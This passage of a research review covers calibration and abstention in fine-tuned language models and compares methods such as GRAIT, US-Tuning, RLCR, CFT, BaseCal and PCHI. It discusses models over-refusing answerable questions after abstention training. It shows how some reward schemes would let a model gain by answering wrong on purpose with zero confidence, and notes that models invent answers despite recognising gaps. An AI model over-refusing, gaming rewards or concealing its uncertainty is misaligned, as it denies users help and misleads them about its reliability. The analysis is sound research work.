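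This seems to contradict Gekhman and colleagues' finding that unknown facts cause the harm, but they measured accuracy, not confidence, and saw the harm only after long training. The type of question may also matter. Practice on difficult science questions can improve a model's reasoning about new ones, which partly justifies its higher confidence, but memorising isolated facts such as birthplaces brings no such improvement.

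Wang and colleagues' remedy, CogCalib, restrains confidence on known material and leaves new material alone. The loss for each example is

ordinary SFT loss + α × calibration term, if the loss on the correct answer is below a threshold t,

ordinary SFT loss alone, otherwise.

The calibration term can be label smoothing or a penalty on low entropy, and α sets its strength. CogCalib also deals with outdated labels by recalculating the threshold t during training, for example after every epoch. It tests the current model on a separate set of questions and picks the threshold that best separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. A fact can therefore be relabeled from unknown to known as the model learns it.

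Across seven tasks, CogCalib cut Llama 3 8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with SFT, with similar accuracy. Its loss threshold identified known and unknown examples with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice tasks and 84% on open questions. The multiple-choice figure is less impressive because a correct option with a probability above 0.5 must be the model's first choice, so a low loss and a right answer almost always occur together.

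A KL penalty on text that doesn't contain the new facts, as in SEAT, has no direct effect on the model's confidence in those facts, and SFT will push that confidence towards 1.

### Questions on other topics

A method that works on the training subject may fail on a different one. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with several methods, then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. They labelled questions as unknown by checking ten of the model's answers to each one against the correct answer, which is about as accurate as detection gets in practice. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their figures, show how often the model was right when it did answer.

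| Method | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered | Right when it answered, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| No training, prompt invites "I don't know" | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.3% | 45% | 72% |
| R-Tuning | 25.1% | 74.9% | 0% | 25% | 67% |
| CRaFT | 27.0% | 57.6% | 15.4% | 32% | 68% |
| GRAIT | 21.9% | 38.8% | 39.3% | 36% | 75% |

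On TriviaQA, GRAIT's refusals were useful because its remaining answers were more often correct. On Natural Questions, it refused 39% of questions, but its accuracy on the rest was still lower than the original model's accuracy on all of them. Telling the original model it could say "I don't know" worked better than any of the training methods.

Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA also reduced accuracy on Natural Questions, so abstention training is not the only cause. This loss of accuracy could hide some real skill in choosing what to decline. But the CRaFT paper's own experiments, which trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, also suggest little such skill. In those experiments, Llama 3 8B declined 53.5% of Natural Questions and was right on 40.9% of the rest, almost the same as its 40.3% accuracy before training. It would have done about as well by declining questions at random and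 answering the others as before.

Transfer was better on multiple-choice questions. After GRAIT training on MMLU, Llama 3 8B declined 21% of ARC-Challenge questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 81% to 89%. Both tests are multiple-choice and cover school science, so this was a smaller change than from TriviaQA to search queries.

The results also depend on the model. An and colleagues tested their method on SimpleQA. Their abstention score is the harmonic mean of the share of unknown questions that the model declines and the share of declined questions that were unknown. Llama 3 8B scored 94.8 and Qwen3 8B scored 67.3. Small models know very few SimpleQA answers, so nearly every refusal is justified, and these scores imply that Llama declined at least 90% of the questions it didn't know but Qwen only about half. On TriviaQA, Qwen scored higher (77.4 to 73.7).

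All of these tests use short answers in English, and a KL penalty on English questions may do little to preserve calibration in Amharic answers. Long answers are also difficult because each sentence depends on the ones before it. If a model gets a botanist's birthplace wrong in its first sentence, it must continue from a mistake that probably wasn't in the text used to protect calibration.

### A later round of fine-tuning

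Developers often fine-tune a model several times, and a method applied in one round doesn't directly control what happens in the next. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five models on sequences of tasks and retested the earlier tasks after each round. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one, including every option whose probability is above a threshold. The threshold is chosen using held-out examples so that the set contains the right answer in a given share of cases, say 90%, called the coverage.

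Coverage can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.80 and a right answer 0.10. If the next round of training lowers the right answer to 0.02, it drops out of the set, but accuracy doesn't change because the model's first choice is wrong both before and after.

Over seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. In the most extreme case, Llama 3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while its accuracy changed by no more than three points. On the hardest sequence, Llama lost 33 points of coverage without any method for preserving old skills, and still lost between 22 and 30 with the ten methods tested. Replaying a small share of earlier examples reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8.

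Two details weaken these results. First, in the only run that the paper shows in full, for Pythia 1.4B on six language tasks, average coverage fell from 0.90 before training to 0.67 after the first round, but recovered to 0.93 after the last. The summary table, however, gives an average loss of 15 points over three runs of the same model and sequence. Second, Pythia had little accuracy to lose. On MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after training on an unrelated task while accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy had been only 30% at the start, no better than guessing.

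Shihab and colleagues address this by refitting the threshold for each task after every round, using 200 held-out examples. On the hardest sequence, this reduced the loss of coverage from 33.1 points to 1.8. Refitting requires knowing which task each new question belongs to. It can also restore coverage by putting more options in every set, so better coverage doesn't show that the model has recovered its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

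Training a model to reason before it answers can also make it less likely to abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites results from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, in which abstention worsened by an average of 24% after reasoning training, even in subjects the training covered. The comparison involved only two pairs of models. The paper accepts that developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since improved abstention with further training for honesty, but argues that this helps mainly when a model already recognises its uncertainty.

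### Declining too much

A model can decline questions it could answer even when the labels are accurate. Li, Tang and Yang (2024) show this in *Know the Unknown* with questions about a supplied passage, where no detector is needed. They paired half the questions with a closely related passage that lacked the answer. For example, a question about the 1905 theory of the photoelectric effect might come with a passage about the effect's discovery in 1887. The models had to reply "Not Provided" when the passage didn't contain the answer.

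Their method, US-Tuning, has two stages. In the first, the model learns from 646 examples to judge whether a passage is "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". In the second, it trains on 300 answerable questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Each question is paired with an extra instruction, such as one about length or tense, and a GPT-4 response that GPT-4 has checked against all the instructions. The second stage is meant to restore the model's willingness to answer without making it ignore the instruction to say "Not Provided". The table gives the percentage of answerable questions that each model answered correctly, followed by the percentage of unanswerable ones that it declined.

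| Training | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 / 58.3 | 85.1 / 63.0 | 86.1 / 74.1 |
| First stage only | 52.4 / 84.4 | 77.5 / 75.8 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| First stage, then ordinary HotpotQA training | 77.0 / 20.9 | 87.1 / 52.4 | 91.3 / 20.8 |
| Both stages of US-Tuning | 79.7 / 93.0 | 87.3 / 75.3 | 87.6 / 81.2 |

Llama 2 lost more than a third of its correct answers in the first stage. The second stage recovered them and raised appropriate refusals further, so over-abstention is not inevitable, but some remained. Llama 2 declined 18.9% of answerable questions after US-Tuning, compared with 12.2% before any training, while its wrong answers to them fell from 8.5% to 1.4%. The drawback was larger for the newer Gemma 3 12B, whose correct answers fell from 94.2% to 84.7% as appropriate refusals rose from 57.4% to 79.9%. Part of the benefit may also come from GPT-4's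 responses, separately from the extra instructions.

The skill carried over to some questions without a passage. On ParaRel, the average precision (AP) of Llama 2's answers rose from 43.4% to 54.7%. However, R-Tuning, which trains directly on such questions, reached 69.5%.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues suggest why some over-refusal remains. For each "I don't know" example, they estimated how much training on it would increase refusals of unknown and of known questions. The two effects had a correlation of 0.886, so the examples that best teach a model to refuse unknown questions also tend to make it refuse more known ones. The network represents known and unknown questions similarly, and an update for one affects the other through shared weights. They conclude that over-refusal "can only be alleviated, but not completely eliminated".

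GRAIT gives more weight to examples with a large difference between the two effects. This weighting increased right answers in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B still answered fewer questions correctly after GRAIT (50.4%) than before (66.8%), though its wrong answers fell from 33.1% to 6.9%.

### Uncertainty that the model does not express

The third row of the US-Tuning table shows the opposite failure. After its first stage of training, Llama 2 declined 84.4% of unanswerable questions, but ordinary training on 300 answerable ones reduced this to 20.9%. When asked only whether the passage was sufficient to answer the question, the same model still scored 66.7%. That score is modest for a choice between two options, but it suggests that the model could often recognise a missing answer and invented one anyway. Li and colleagues attribute this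 to the HotpotQA training examples, in which the instruction to say "Not Provided" never applied, so the model learned to ignore it.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) gives similar evidence. The study fine-tuned a model on HotpotQA, which made it much more likely to invent answers, and tested it on FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises. After only 60 further training steps on examples of honest answers and refusals, the model regained much of its honesty. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model could still recognize what it didn't know and had only stopped saying so.

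This is encouraging for developers, because restoring a habit takes less training than restoring lost knowledge. But a fast recovery alone doesn't prove this interpretation, since a model can also learn a new habit of declining in a few steps. Kang and colleagues' control would help test it. If 60 training steps with randomly placed "I don't know" labels restored as much honesty, the model would have learned to decline more often rather than recovered its sense of when to decline.

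A method that limits forgetting may also fail to protect the confidence a model states in words. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tested one such method, FINCH, by asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In one setting, ordinary SFT worsened the Brier score of these ratings by 14.7 points, and FINCH worsened it by 9.1. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so some of the damage may come from extra wrong answers. Comparing the stated ratings with the token probabilities of the same answers, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether the model had lost information about its uncertainty or only stopped stating it.

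## Is it better to reward or repair calibration than to protect it?

Masks, loss terms and KL penalties are meant to keep fine-tuning from damaging calibration. A developer can instead reward the model for stating an accurate confidence, or accept the damage and correct the confidence afterwards. These alternatives matter most for preference training and reinforcement learning, where methods that work token by token can do little.

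In SFT, every position has a target token, so a developer can mask "Lyon" and still train on the rest of the sentence. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response and gets one score, and the update makes all the response's tokens more or less likely together. The score does not identify which word was a guess. The model also wrote the response itself, so the response rarely contains the confident conflicts that EAFT was designed to catch.

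Scoring right answers 1 and everything else 0 also rewards guessing. If a model has a 40% chance of naming a botanist's birthplace correctly, a guess scores 0.4 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. The guess scores the same whether the model expresses doubt or certainty, so this reward, unlike cross-entropy, gives the model no incentive to preserve its uncertainty.

In RLHF, the reward model's score may favour confidence. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models prefer confident responses, whether or not they are right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes Leng's remedy as adding stated confidence scores to the reward model's training. A reward model trained this way can learn to score "I am 95% sure" below "I am 40% sure" when the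 answer is poor. The remedy changes how responses are judged and leaves the rest of RLHF as it was.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani's team, at MIT, works with answers that a program can check, so it needs no reward model. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of its own uncertainty, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

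c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for that answer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (a bluff) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 (false modesty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary reward would average 0.5 in all three rows. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average RLCR reward is

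p² − (q − p)².

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties and show that they hold for other scoring rules only if the penalty is bounded.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule without such a bound, and it can reward deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average if it answered honestly, but 0 if it gave an answer it knew to be wrong and stated zero confidence. The deliberately wrong answer would earn more whenever the chance of being right was below about 65%. Earlier methods that rewarded only calibration have a similar weakness, because a model can get a perfect calibration score by being wrong on purpose and stating zero confidence.

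RLCR does not teach abstention. If the checker counts "I don't know" as wrong, that answer scores at most 0, while a guess with calibrated confidence scores p² on average, where p is the chance of being right. The model should therefore still guess when unsure and state a low confidence. RLCR also gives a calibrated model less incentive to improve on hard questions than an ordinary correctness reward does. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the average reward under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under the correctness reward.

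### How RLCR performed in and out of domain

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B, a pretrained model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the two needed to answer it. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with three ways of getting a better confidence score from the model trained the ordinary way. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

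| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL, answer's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary RL, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
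| Ordinary RL, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the ECE equaled the error rate on both sets of tests (37% and 46%), and the AUROC was 0.50. A model that gave every answer 100% confidence would get the same figures. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

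In the first row, the pretrained model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a method that protected it perfectly would have preserved almost no useful information. Pretrained models can have informative probabilities but still need to be taught to report them in words.

On HotpotQA, repairing the ordinary model's calibration worked nearly as well as RLCR. The separate classifier came close to RLCR on both measures, and the answer's token probabilities ranked answers better than RLCR did. The token probabilities had poor ECE, but a simple rescaling might have corrected it, and the main comparison does not include one. RLCR's clearest advantage was on the other six datasets, where it had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC, though its average ECE of 0.21 was still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several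 incompatible answers to the same question.

A second experiment, on mathematics, was less favourable to RLCR. RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 and the classifier's was 0.78. A short round of SFT before RLCR, on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on unrelated tests from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the SFT caused forgetting, which is the kind of damage that protection is meant to prevent.

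Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the HotpotQA model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Training towards calibrated entropy scores

A single right or wrong answer is little evidence of whether the model had a 40% or a 70% chance of being right. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) therefore give the model a graded target for each question, which they build in three stages.

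The method first samples several answers from the model and turns each into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). It then measures how much the answers differ using von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of a normalised table of similarities between answers. If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If half mean one thing and half mean something unrelated, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. This measure is similar to semantic entropy but doesn't require sorting the answers into groups.

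Second, they convert the entropy s into a probability of error with Platt scaling:

probability of error = 1 / (1 + exp(−(As + B))),

where A and B are two numbers fitted on held-out questions with known answers. Third, they use reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter to state an uncertainty u close to this target. The reward is

1 − max(0.05, |u − target|),

so any value within five points of the target gets the maximum. The Platt scaling step is essential. If the target were simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this reward would favour extremes. A model with a 70% chance of being wrong would earn most by stating 95%.

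The answers are fixed before this training starts, so the model cannot earn reward by answering badly on purpose. The adapter can be switched on only after the model has answered, so its answers stay the same. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The Brier method used the same procedure but rewarded the model for a low Brier score against right-or-wrong labels.

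| Method | Familiar datasets: ECE | AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| No training, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy targets | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The two rewards produced almost the same discrimination, so the advantage of entropy targets lies in the level of confidence. That advantage was largest on GSM8K, but one new dataset is weak evidence of general transfer, because a model's average confidence can match its accuracy on a single test by chance. The Brier reward here also differs from RLCR, which trains answers and confidence together.

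Like other measures based on agreement between samples, the uncertainty targets are low when every sample contains the same misconception, so training teaches the model to state high confidence in it. Jenane and colleagues tested only one model, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair leaves the model's weights alone and divides every logit by one number, the temperature τ, before the softmax:

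pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

A temperature τ above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 concentrates them. A developer chooses τ to minimise cross-entropy on questions with known answers. The table applies τ = 2 to two invented questions.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 1, τ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
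| Question 2, before | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Question 2, τ = 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Temperature scaling keeps the options within each question in the same order of probability, so it cannot change the model's answer or its accuracy. It can change which questions the model is more confident about. The model was surer of its answer to question 2 before scaling and is surer of its answer to question 1 afterwards. This may change the AUROC a little, but the temperature adds no information about which answers are wrong.

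One temperature also may not suit every kind of question. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted temperatures for four models trained with RLHF or DPO. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the best temperature was 2.18 on multiple-choice questions but 0.53 on Alpaca's general instructions. On the multiple-choice test, a temperature of 2.18 reduced the ECE from 0.178 to 0.022, while 0.53 increased it to 0.251 because it made an overconfident model more confident.

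### Further fine-tuning after alignment

Xiao and colleagues repair the weights instead. They start from models that have already been through RLHF or DPO because, they say, developers often have access only to the final version. They trace the overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched their preferences would give it 70% of the pair's combined probability. Preference training tends to push that share well above 70%. They argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

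Their basic remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is ordinary SFT on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions about medicine, elementary science and the subjects in MMLU. A second version, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the question text, which raises accuracy, and adds a loss term for ECE. To compute that term, they group the training questions by the model's confidence and measure the accuracy of each group. If the answers with confidence between 0.9 and 1 are right 70% of the time, the target confidence for the model's top option becomes 0.70 for every question in that group. They alternate between updating these targets and training the model towards them.

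The table gives the ECE on new questions from the same sources, followed by the ECE on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

| Model | After alignment | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 | 0.090 / 0.081 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 0.047 / 0.067 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.099 / 0.078 |
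| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 | 0.098 / 0.073 |

CFT reduced ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%. The researchers report CFT without the ECE term because adding it made little difference. The improvement therefore came from simple supervised training on correct letters, as the argument about proper scoring rules would predict. RCFT, which includes the term, reached an ECE of 4.74–9.89%. The models also kept most of what they had learned from alignment. GPT-4 preferred the CFT model's responses to the original's in 46–62% of comparisons.

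RCFT raised accuracy on the familiar sources by 17 to 23 points, to as much as 85%, but its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about the same as CFT's. A gain this large from 3,000 questions is hard to explain as new knowledge, and may reflect something the training and test questions have in common. The ECE term's confidence targets are also based on each group's accuracy on the training questions, so they rise as the model memorises the answers.

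### What the theory of calibratable models assumes

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between CFT and RCFT with a threshold. They define a target model as the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than this is in the "calibratable regime", where it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A more accurate model is in the "non-calibratable regime", where some calibration error is unavoidable. In the calibratable regime, they prove that for any given accuracy there is a model with

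ECE ≤ 2 × (target model's accuracy − model's accuracy).

If the target model's accuracy is 60%, the bound guarantees that some model with 50% accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.20. A badly trained model with the same 50% accuracy can have a higher ECE.

The proofs of the bounds assume that a model can represent any probability distribution over responses, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the threshold depends on the limits of current architectures. A model with unlimited flexibility that was right 85% of the time could give its top answer a probability of 0.85 on every question, and its ECE would be zero. The same method would calibrate such a model at any accuracy, so the second regime must come from what training can achieve in practice, which the theory does not derive.

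The theory also does not specify where the threshold lies. The researchers infer that aligned models are below it because CFT calibrated them well, and that RCFT models are above it because some error remained. The regimes usefully describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but a developer cannot use them to predict whether a particular model can be repaired.

### CALM

Jin and colleagues, who include several of the CFT researchers, try to build a temperature-like correction into the weights so that it works on new subjects. Their method, Calibration for Large Models via Bilevel Optimization (CALM), gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and shift during training. The lower level of the optimization trains the model on correct answers in the usual way. The upper level, which needs no correct answers, adjusts the temperatures and shifts to raise the entropy of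 the model's predictions on separate text while keeping the model close to the best fit on its training data.

Raising an overconfident model's entropy is reasonable. The researchers argue that as entropy rises, the model may pass through a point where its confidence matches its accuracy. However, nothing in the objective makes it stop at that point.

The table gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions. The corrections in the third to fifth columns were fitted on Alpaca, and those in the last two were fitted on similar multiple-choice questions.

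| Model | Before | Temperature, Alpaca | CFT, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca | Temperature, similar questions | CALM, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

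CALM was the best correction for three of the four models when the training data were of a different kind. With matching data, temperature scaling was always the best and took less than a minute, whereas CALM took about two hours and used more than twice as much memory.

CALM's results also vary a lot between runs. Over three random seeds, Mistral's average ECE was 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121, and its accuracy fell from 59.8% to about 51%. The researchers chose the learning rates that gave each model the lowest ECE. The scores they list for those settings are the same as the reported test results, so they may have used the same questions to choose the learning rates and to test the models. On open questions, the average ECE, measured by agreement between samples, fell only from 0.085 to 0.067.

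The comparison also raises doubts about CFT. Every model trained with it on similar multiple-choice questions had an ECE of about 0.24, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 in the original study. The later study used a learning rate twenty times as high and a different version of the loss, which may explain the gap. Whether CFT repairs calibration seems to depend heavily on its settings.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

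If the pretrained model was well calibrated and the developer still has it, the developer can use its confidence in place of the tuned model's. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, DACA (2025), which works on multiple-choice questions. DACA finds questions on which both models choose the same option and fits a temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities into line with the pretrained model's. It doesn't need to know the correct answers. Limiting it to shared answers makes sense because the pretrained model's confidence in one option is weak evidence about whether a different option is right.

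BaseCal extends the idea to open questions. In the first version, BaseCal-ReEval, the tuned model writes a response, the pretrained model reads it, and the confidence is the average probability that the pretrained model gives to its tokens. This takes an extra pass through a second large model for every response. The second version, BaseCal-Proj, avoids most of that cost. The researchers train a linear map from the tuned model's last activation h to the pretrained model's activation on the same text,

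predicted activation = Wh + b,

and feed the result into the pretrained model's output layer to get the probabilities.

The table gives the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Only temperature scaling used correct answers.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's own probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
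| DACA | – | – | – | – | 0.047 |
| BaseCal-ReEval | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.187 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
| BaseCal-Proj | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.034 |

BaseCal nearly matched temperature scaling on TriviaQA and MMLU without labels, but a large error remained on the other three datasets. Averaging over tokens may be part of the reason. If a model gives the first piece of a surname a probability of 0.40 and the next two pieces 0.99 each, the average is 0.79, but the probability it gives the whole name is only 0.39.

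BaseCal was much less affected than temperature scaling by a change of dataset. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama's linear map on one of the four open-question datasets and tested it on another, the average ECE was about the same as when they trained and tested on the same dataset. With temperature scaling, the change raised ECE by an average of 0.089.

They conclude that post-training does not entirely destroy calibration information, because a linear map can recover it from the tuned model's activations. That supports the view that uncertainty is unexpressed rather than erased, but a lower ECE could also come from lower confidence overall. The Brier scores help to distinguish these explanations. On TriviaQA, temperature scaling scored 0.170, BaseCal-ReEval 0.172 and BaseCal-Proj 0.185, so the borrowed confidence did no better than a rescaling. On MMLU, the same methods scored 0.202,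 0.147 and 0.150. Their ECEs were almost equal, so the borrowed confidence must have separated right from wrong answers better. DACA also fits only a temperature but scored 0.180, so some of that gap may come from how each method measures confidence.

BaseCal suits general post-training better than fine-tuning on new facts. If a model has just learned that a botanist was born in Lyon, the pretrained model may still give "Lyon" a probability of 0.05. BaseCal would then give the correct answer low confidence. A strong KL penalty can leave a model underconfident about what it has learned for the same reason.

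### Corrections while the model answers

An adapter ensemble is another way to lower a model's confidence. A developer trains several LoRA adapters on the same data from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If the adapters assign high probability to different answers, the average is more evenly spread. This requires several training runs and several passes per answer, and it does not help when all the adapters have learned the same wrong answer.

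Li's team corrects the stated confidence inside the network. They asked two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, to solve mathematics problems and then fill in a field saying "yes" or "no" to whether they were confident. Qwen said "yes" 97.5% of the time. Their method, probe-conditioned head intervention (PCHI), trains a probe halfway through the network to recognise a confident answer that is wrong. If the probe's score s is at least 0.5, PCHI multiplies the output of each attention head in the next four layers by

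1 + (g − 1)s,

where g is a number learned for that head. With g = 0.2 and s = 0.8, the head's output shrinks to 36% of its size. If s is below 0.5, nothing changes. The intervention happens after the model has written its answer, so accuracy stays the same.

When applied just before the "yes" or "no", PCHI changed 82.2% of Qwen's wrong "yes" responses to "no", along with 10.8% of the right ones. The ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117 and the AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903. A gentler version, applied to the five preceding tokens, had an ECE of 0.092 and changed only 5.1% of the right "yes" responses. Gemma improved less, with its AUROC rising from 0.768 to 0.817.

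Qwen's large rise in AUROC is better evidence of unexpressed uncertainty than a fall in ECE would be, because uniformly lowering confidence could not produce it. But the probe and the head settings were fitted to 5,000 labelled problems from the same dataset as the test problems, so they may partly be detecting the kind of problem on which the model tends to fail. Li and colleagues also do not compare PCHI with showing users the probe's score, which would be easier and might be as informative.

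### Choosing between the approaches

The approaches differ in what a developer must have. The KL penalty in the first row stands for protection.

| Approach | Correct answers needed | Base model needed | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Only the ordinary training data | During training | Base model's predictions at each step |
| RLCR | For every training question | No | Longer responses |
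| Entropy targets | To fit two numbers | No | Several samples per training question |
| Temperature scaling | To fit one number | No | Almost none |
| CFT | For 3,000 questions | No | One more fine-tuning run |
| CALM | For the lower level only | No | About two hours on one GPU |
| DACA | None | While fitting | Running both models on the fitting questions |
| BaseCal-ReEval | None | For every response | A second model's pass per response |
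| BaseCal-Proj | None | While fitting, then its output layer | One matrix multiplication per token |
| PCHI | For 5,000 problems | No | A probe and rescaled heads |

Temperature scaling is hard to improve on when a developer has a labelled set of questions like those users will ask and only token probabilities matter. Protection is more attractive when the questions are too varied for one temperature to suit them all. BaseCal is the closest alternative in that case, because it also relies on the pretrained model and does not interfere with training. For confidence stated in words, the evidence is strongest for rewards. Neither protection nor BaseCal helps much there if the base model could not state its confidence accurately.

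The approaches also differ in whether they can recover lost information. Temperature scaling can't, and BaseCal-Proj and PCHI can recover only what the tuned model's activations still contain. BaseCal-ReEval can recover even what fine-tuning erased, because it uses the base model, which still has that information. RLCR and CFT can teach a new signal from labels, but that signal may not extend to subjects outside their training data.

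Damani and colleagues compared a reward with classifiers and a probe, and the reward clearly outperformed them only on new datasets. Jin and colleagues compared temperature scaling with two methods that change the weights, and which worked best depended on whether the data matched. None of these direct comparisons includes a model that a mask or a KL penalty had protected during its original fine-tuning. The repair studies began with models that were already overconfident, and the RLCR experiments left out the KL penalty, so they do not show how much damage would remain to repair in a protected model.
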